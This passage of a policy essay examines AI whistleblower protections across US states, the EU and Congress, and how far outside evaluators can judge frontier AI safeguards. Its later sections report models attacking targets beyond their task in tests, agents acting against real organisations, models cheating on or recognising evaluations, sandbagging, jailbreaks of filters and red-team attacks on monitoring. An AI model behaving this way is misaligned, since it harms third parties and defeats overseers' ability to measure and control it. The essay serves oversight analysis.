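"Substantial" is harder to interpret, because SB 53 doesn't say how likely the harm must be. Federal law has long used nearly the same phrase to protect government employees, and courts applying it consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how bad it would be. In 2010, a federal appeals court held that the law protected a US Park Police chief who had warned that too few officers were patrolling a busy parkway. She was essentially warning that a safeguard was inadequate, and the law protected her without requiring a fatal crash to happen first. California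 courts don't have to follow that case, but they may find it persuasive.

A 10% yearly risk of mass death would surely count as substantial. If the risk were 0.1%, the company could call the danger speculative, and the engineer could reply that even a small chance of 1,000 deaths is serious. A judge settling that dispute would come close to ruling on how much risk is tolerable, but only to decide whether the company could punish the engineer.

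The danger must also result from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 counts large property losses as catastrophic, but the danger must be to "public health or safety", so property damage alone may not qualify. The law might not protect an engineer who warned officials that a model could steal billions from banks without hurting anyone.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the Hugging Face attack as a test case. According to the paper, it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who noticed before the attack that the test environment was weak and told the government. In California, she would have needed to argue that the weakness could have led to a catastrophe, not just to a break-in at another company.

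"Reasonable cause" gives her some room for error. Suppose she doesn't know that another team monitors accounts and stops 95% of the attempts that get past the filter. Then only five attempts a year succeed instead of 100, and the true yearly risk is about 0.5%. Her estimate is 20 times too high, but it may still be reasonable given what she could see. The company could argue that she should have asked about other safeguards before going to the Attorney General, so she would be wise to ask in writing first.

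Even if a court protects her job, her report may not change the safeguards. The Attorney General can pass it to lawmakers, the federal government or other state agencies, but can't seek an SB 53 penalty if A hasn't violated the Act.

### Illinois, New York and the European Union

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's frontier AI bill, copies most of California's whistleblower section, including the definition of a covered employee and the internal reporting channel. It adds Illinois's emergency management agency to the list of recipients for protected reports. But it leaves out California's rules on the burden of proof, legal fees and injunctions, and says that it creates no private right to sue.

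An Illinois engineer may be better protected under the state's general Whistleblower Act. Since 2025, it has covered employees who tell the government about a practice they believe in good faith poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and it lets them sue. The danger doesn't have to be catastrophic, and the employee doesn't have to work in safety.

New York also relies on a general law, Section 740 of its Labor Law, which protects employees who report either a suspected violation or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It covers former employees and many independent contractors. Employees usually have to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as an imminent and serious danger. In both New York and Illinois, the engineer could report A's weak filter without having to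 show that it might hurt more than 50 people.

In the EU, by contrast, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Because Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risk, the engineer wouldn't separately have to show danger if she had reasonable grounds to believe that A had left such a risk unmitigated. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a law without clearly breaking its wording, which would help her if A claimed that a weak filter technically complied.

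The directive protects contractors and former workers as well as employees. It also protects people who go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. The European Commission opened an encrypted, anonymous reporting channel to the AI Office in November 2025. The AI Office could respond to a report by requesting documents or evaluating the model.

But the directive works through national laws, so an engineer in OpenAI's Dublin office could use it much more easily than one in San Francisco. The San Francisco engineer could send the same report to the AI Office, but she might be unable to sue in a European court if she lost her job.

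| Law | Who can use it? | Can they report weak safeguards if the company followed its framework? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Only if the danger results from a catastrophic risk |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California |
| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | Employees generally | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |
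| New York, Labor Law section 740 | Employees, former employees and many contractors | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |
| EU, whistleblower directive | Workers, former workers and contractors | Yes, as a suspected breach of Article 55 |
| US, AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not enacted) | Employees, former employees and independent contractors | Yes, if the company failed to respond properly to a danger |

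### The federal bill

In May 2025, Republican Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate. It would protect people who report violations of federal law on AI, or security failures that could let foreign entities steal the technology. It would also protect people who report that a company failed to respond appropriately to a specific danger from AI, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

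That last ground fits inadequate safeguards unusually well. The engineer at A could argue that one weak filter is not an appropriate response to a model that can coach a novice through making a pathogen. She wouldn't have to show that A broke a law or violated its framework, or that the harm would reach SB 53's threshold. For this reason, Sayidali and colleagues consider the bill the strongest proposal so far, and they say it suits uncertain risks better than SB 53 does.

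The bill would let a worker who suffered retaliation recover double back pay with interest, plus compensatory damages, Hansen reports for MeriTalk. It allows six years to bring a claim but, unlike the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, offers no reward for a successful report.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could exclude evaluators whom developers contract to test their models, and employees who report breaches of state AI laws. Legal 500 reads the bill as covering independent contractors, so the gap for evaluators may apply to those who work for an outside organisation. Excluding them would be a serious mistake, because an evaluator may see a safeguard fail before the company has decided what to tell the public.

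The bill has support but has not passed Congress. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups urged the Senate committee responsible for the bill to back it. By June 2026, the committee had taken no recorded action, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress normally passes every year.

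In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Legal 500 still listed the bill as pending on 5 November. Congress had also not passed the defence bill by 17 November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described its future as uncertain. Both bills lapse in early January unless Congress passes them.

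### What employees have disclosed

The best-known dispute over employees' freedom to speak began when Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024. The company asked him to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and if he refused, he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. After press coverage, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce such promises.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, since many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. SB 53 partly addresses these complaints by protecting disclosures about danger. But it protects only disclosures to officials and certain people inside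 the company, so it might not invalidate a contract that banned only public criticism.

Unlike the exit agreements and the letter, William Saunders's testimony to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 concerned a particular safeguard. Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal its most advanced models. An expert could have checked this claim against the company's records, which is much harder to do with a general warning.

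Several departures and protests in early 2026 attracted wide attention but provided less evidence about safeguards:

- Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. He wrote that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but didn't identify a failed safeguard.
- Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT.
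- Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk anyway.
- Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March over the company's own Pentagon agreement. She said it had announced the deal before defining the guardrails.

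Kalinowski's complaint comes closest to addressing whether safeguards are adequate, though it concerned limits on military use rather than a capability threshold. The other complaints were mainly about values or business strategy. A regulator couldn't use a resignation letter like Sharma's to decide whether a filter works.

OpenAI's firing of a senior safety executive in January involved a more direct dispute about whether a product was safe to release. Sayidali and colleagues report that she lost her job within weeks of objecting to a launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. SB 53 would probably not have protected her for objecting, because even serious child-safety failures rarely fit its definition of catastrophic risk.

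Other employees may have gone to officials privately. In *Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During a Starting Point Interview*, published by his office, Senator Chuck Grassley says AI whistleblowers have told him "things aren't right". The public can't judge those reports, but confidential disclosure is sometimes the responsible choice. For example, an engineer who posted a working jailbreak online to prove that a filter was weak would help the attackers the filter was meant to stop.

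From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an anonymized annual summary of reports from covered employees. The summary should at least show whether employees are using the law.

### Why an insider may stay silent or be wrong

The risk of losing equity can deter employees from reporting inadequate safeguards more than the risk of losing a salary. Suppose an engineer earns $400,000 a year and holds $5 million in shares that she can sell only with the company's permission. If she lost her job for a year, double back pay under the federal bill would give her $800,000. She might seek the value of the shares as compensatory damages, but she would have to win that claim in court, perhaps years later. A clear ban on cancelling or freezing earned equity in retaliation would help her more than a larger multiple of back pay.

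Anonymity is also hard to keep in a specialised field. If only three people ran the test that a report describes, managers can guess who wrote it. They may not fire that employee, but they could leave her out of the next project or criticise her work to colleagues. The few companies that train frontier models compete for the same staff, so she may worry about her reputation at all of them. California's burden of proof helps an employee after a dismissal, but it does little if her career stalls without one.

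Companies have legitimate reasons for some secrecy, since a report on a weak filter may contain instructions for getting past it. Limiting protected disclosures to officials and certain people inside the company reduces this danger, but those officials may not be able to assess what they receive. An Attorney General's office has lawyers who can compare a framework with a company's records, though few of them could say whether a jailbreak that took 40 hours to find is alarming or normal for a well-protected model.

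Britain's AI Security Institute could probably judge whether the safeguards are adequate, but SB 53 doesn't protect an employee who asks the institute. She could instead go to its US counterpart, CAISI, which is a federal authority. California could also arrange for CAISI or another expert body to examine reports for the Attorney General, with strict rules on who sees the details. The experts could then ask the employee for test records and check whether she had overlooked another safeguard.

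A system that relies on whistleblowers would still depend on an employee noticing the problem. The people who built a filter may overlook its weaknesses because they share the assumptions that caused them. A regulator that waited for whistleblowers would learn only about failures that an employee had noticed and was willing to risk a career to report.

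## Can anyone outside the developers yet judge whether safeguards suffice?

Outside testers can attack a filter themselves to find its weaknesses, without waiting for an employee to report them. Government institutes, nonprofits and security firms did this often in 2025 and 2026 and found real weaknesses. Deciding that a model's safeguards are good enough is a much bigger task, and it depends on what the outsiders have to work with.

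### What an outsider needs

A complete outside judgement would require:

- access to the safeguards as users will meet them, and to internal evidence such as logs, earlier tests and known failures
- a threat model that describes which attackers the safeguards have to stop
- tests strong enough to find the failures that those attackers would find
- time to run the tests and look into odd results
- a criterion for passing, fixed before the results come in

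A team that has everything it needs except strong tests might approve a filter that fails against the first serious attacker. Nobody currently has a criterion for passing, because no law or technical standard sets a required result for safeguards against catastrophic misuse.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks for evaluators with expertise, including in how tests go wrong, and independence, which rules out owning its shares. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that evaluators also need freedom to publish and access that includes the model's training and the workings of its safeguards. These four conditions do not include time or a criterion for passing, though an evaluator with full access but only two days to use it would learn little.

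Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He argues that an auditor with a million documents gets no further than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

### Tests that attack the safeguards

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested safeguards since at least May 2024. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. The experts eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

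The hours a human expert needs to break a safeguard measure its strength, much as UL rates a safe by how many minutes it resists. They don't establish whether seven hours is enough. That might stop a bored student, but it would barely delay an organised group with a month to spend. The measure may also become less reliable. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so expert hours may no longer reflect the effort an attack takes.

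CAISI, the institute's US counterpart, compared models instead. In its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), it sent overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the US models. A buyer could use these results to choose between the models, but they aren't enough for a regulator to conclude that the US models were safe, because an 8% compliance rate would be terrible for requests about nerve agents.

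Outside tests can also improve a product quickly. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. OpenAI said it had fixed them within one business day.

Other testers attacked the monitoring that companies use to catch their own models misbehaving. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system in early 2026. In October, METR published the results of another three-week exercise, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, attacked OpenAI's system. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Since one or two people found them in three weeks, the companies have probably missed others in their own testing.

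A larger share of outside work measures capability. AISI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a set of 95 cyber tasks, and the model passed 71.4% of the expert-level ones, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It also completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network in two of ten attempts. AISI and CAISI together found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed US models on cyber capability. These results help establish whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, but a model could get the same scores whatever the quality of its safeguards.

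### How to read the GPT-6 Astra result

On 28 September 2026, AISI published a test of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model sometimes attacked targets outside its assigned task, without being asked, by tampering with software that other people rely on (a supply-chain attack). Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

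AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous hacking content, so the 29.2% measures the model's behaviour without them. It is not the failure rate of the full set of safeguards that OpenAI ships with Astra.

To estimate what users would face, an outsider also needs to know how many of these attacks the shipped safeguards would stop. About 15% of runs would still end in an attack if the safeguards stopped half of them, and about 0.3% if they stopped 99%. AISI's result is compatible with either figure. Switching the classifiers back on might not show this, since a filter built to catch malicious users could miss a model that goes beyond a legitimate request. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions would probably matter more.

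The finding still bears on whether the safeguards are adequate, because OpenAI's Astra system card describes the model's own alignment as "the primary lever" for prevention, with monitoring as a further layer. If the model misbehaves more often in some settings, the other layers have to catch more misbehavior.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models the other way round. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour (about one in 1,600 tasks) and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both results can be right, because a difficult hacking task gives a model a reason to attack someone, which ordinary coding rarely does. An evaluator who ran only one of these tests would get the ranking wrong for the other setting. Apollo Research also examines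 behaviour more than safeguards. Its July assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, on its *Scheming research* page, looked for strategic deception and sabotage.

### Reviews of a developer's whole argument

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closest to an outside judgement of adequacy. Anthropic writes a report arguing that a certain kind of risk is very low. METR reads it alongside some of the non-public evidence, questions the company, and publishes its view of the argument.

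The first review, by METR (2025), concerned sabotage, meaning harm a model might do by working against its developer. METR saw an internal critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team, samples of test data, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions the argument depended on, but could not publish the answers at the time.

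METR (2026) received an unredacted sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the redactions in the public version, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons for them. METR judged the risk low but asked for deeper analysis, according to a machine-written summary on the news aggregator PulseAugur. One of its concerns was that the model might recognise tests and behave better during them.

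In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about the danger of models automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages missing from the public report. METR expected Anthropic to change its public report in the ways the updated review anticipated.

This method has a big advantage over a jailbreak test because a reviewer can notice when a danger is missing from the argument. But Anthropic writes the argument, produces most of the evidence and chooses the words "very low", so METR assesses the company's claim with no outside limit on risk to judge it against. The sabotage and research reviews cover what the model might do or speed up, not whether a novice could get past its filters to make a weapon. METR has mostly used the method where the company says the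 risk is very low, so nobody knows how well it would work if a reviewer's disagreement threatened a launch worth billions.

METR has tried to cover several companies at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participant provided its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. The participants approved what METR could disclose. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), the central question was whether AIs could already start "rogue deployments", running inside a company without its permission.

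| Outside work | Design | What it judged |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, biological safeguards | Timed expert attacks | Safeguard strength |
| CAISI, DeepSeek models | Malicious requests with a common jailbreak | Safeguard strength |
| METR and Redwood Research, company monitoring | Three-week attacks by one or two people | Safeguard strength |
| SecureBio, GPT-6 Astra | Biology tests, and harmful and harmless requests | Capability and safeguard strength |
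| AISI, GPT-5.5 | 95 cyber tasks and a simulated break-in | Capability |
| AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 | Joint cyber evaluation | Capability |
| Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* | Attacks on real software and hardware | Capability |
| AISI, GPT-6 Astra | Simulations with cyber classifiers off | Model behaviour |
| Apollo Research, GPT-5.6 Sol | Tests for deception and sabotage | Model behaviour |
| METR, Anthropic's risk reports | Review of the argument and private evidence | Overall adequacy, for particular risks |

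### Why finding a flaw is easier than ruling one out

One working jailbreak proves that a filter has a hole. If testers find none, the filter may still have holes, but the failed attempts let them estimate an upper limit on how common holes are.

Suppose each attempt has the same chance, p, of getting past a filter, and the attempts are independent. The chance that 300 attempts in a row all fail is (1 − p)^300. To find the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

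(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01.

Even after 300 attempts without a failure, a filter's failure rate could still be about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of attempts. A filter that missed only 0.1% of attempts would leave a tenth as much risk, and it would pass the same 300-attempt test about 74% of the time. Testers who see no failures therefore can't tell whether their filter misses 1% of attempts or 0.1%.

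Real attempts are rarely independent. Testers might try ten methods with 30 wordings each. If all the wordings of a method succeed or fail together, the 300 attempts count as only ten, and even if none succeeds, the failure rate could be as high as 26%.

Attackers also adapt, so how many hours they spend may matter more than how many messages they send. Suppose a red team works for 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If discoveries arrive at a steady rate, that rate could still be one every 1,000 hours. At that rate, attackers around the world could expect to find about 100 in 100,000 hours of work.

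A clean result also covers only what the testers looked for. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, but officials could learn little from that about narrower jailbreaks, like the one that apparently led to the model's suspension.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere, or hide an ability. Testers can't correct for this by making more attempts, because every attempt has the same bias.

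AISI has shown how hard it is to detect sandbagging, which is when a model underperforms on purpose. In an exercise it published in December 2025, one team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities. The exercise evaluated ten detection methods, but a second team could not reliably tell which models were sandbagging.

Tests are also hard to disguise. In April 2026, AISI placed an open-source agent in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. AISI reported in July that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats can get a high score without the skill the test was meant to measure.

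Even the tester's identity can affect the result. Researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer models no longer do.

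Chiodo proposes sampling how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that random samples don't help people anticipate problems. Both are right about what their approaches add. An evaluator would probably want records of real use as well as tests, but an outsider can get those records only from the developer.

These problems affect some safeguards more than others. A separate filter that scores messages has no goals and no reason to behave differently for a tester, so testing it is much more reliable than testing the model's own restraint. Outsiders are therefore better placed to judge protection against misuse than protection against a model that acts on its own.

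### Too little time and too few people

In 2025, METR expressed concern about having relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR also said that testing capabilities before release was not enough by itself to manage risk.

A short test can make a model look safer than it is. AISI found that models solved harder tasks when it let them use more computing power. An evaluator with a week and a small budget may report that a model can't do something when the model only needed more time to work.

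After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had two days at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, added that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

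More money would help only partly. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it can now afford larger projects. But Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't cover. Developers also want to hire the people who could fill those places.

Outsiders also have to contain the models they test, and realistic tests are more dangerous to run because they need realistic environments. In 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs, when agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents live internet access and switched off the cyber classifiers, but nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet, according to OpenAI. AISI has since tightened internet access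 and is adding real-time monitoring, SecurityBrief UK reports.

### Evaluators test what developers let them test

AISI's work with Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it receives model access and computing credits from the companies it evaluates. If a company withdrew this support, METR would still be independent but would lose most of its evidence.

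Developers can have good reasons to stop outside testing. Anthropic paused external cyber testing after its models broke into real systems during evaluations, and announced on 31 August 2026 that it had resumed, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026). The pause was prudent, but it also meant that Anthropic decided when outsiders could examine one of the risks that worried them most.

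To reduce this dependence, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged on 12 September to embed outside evaluators in the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Ten days later, OpenAI set out four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

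The negotiations were difficult. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The fear is understandable, since the training details that are relevant to a model's risks can also be commercially valuable. Anthropic later became more open.

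### What the pledges have produced

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its risk assessment teams. They still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

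METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic has two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish without approval, while those in the bottom tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

The consulting firm Accenture is a more awkward choice. Anthropic pays for its evaluation work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

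OpenAI's programme began badly when the company dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, and that one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed that description, but whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less.

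The agreements that OpenAI announced in November give its four assessors much less access than METR has at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. From early December, Transluce's staff can review many records from earlier training and test runs. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI also approves the staff but doesn't pay them.

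Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee gets the complete findings, so OpenAI's overseers may know about a serious problem when the public doesn't. Transluce plans to report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. This would at least let readers see the limits of the evidence.

METR's work at OpenAI will also be narrower than METR proposed, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that Mother Jones quotes. thezvi considers the four assessors credible and their projects valuable, but concludes the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

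Closer access could make evaluators less independent. Chiodo worries that evaluators who are given a desk and invited to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

METR has published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report since it announced the new access, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and one on automated research. The report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, where the risk of misuse by novices is most relevant, went to SecureBio instead. SecureBio is in the bottom tier, so it needs Anthropic's approval to publish its findings.
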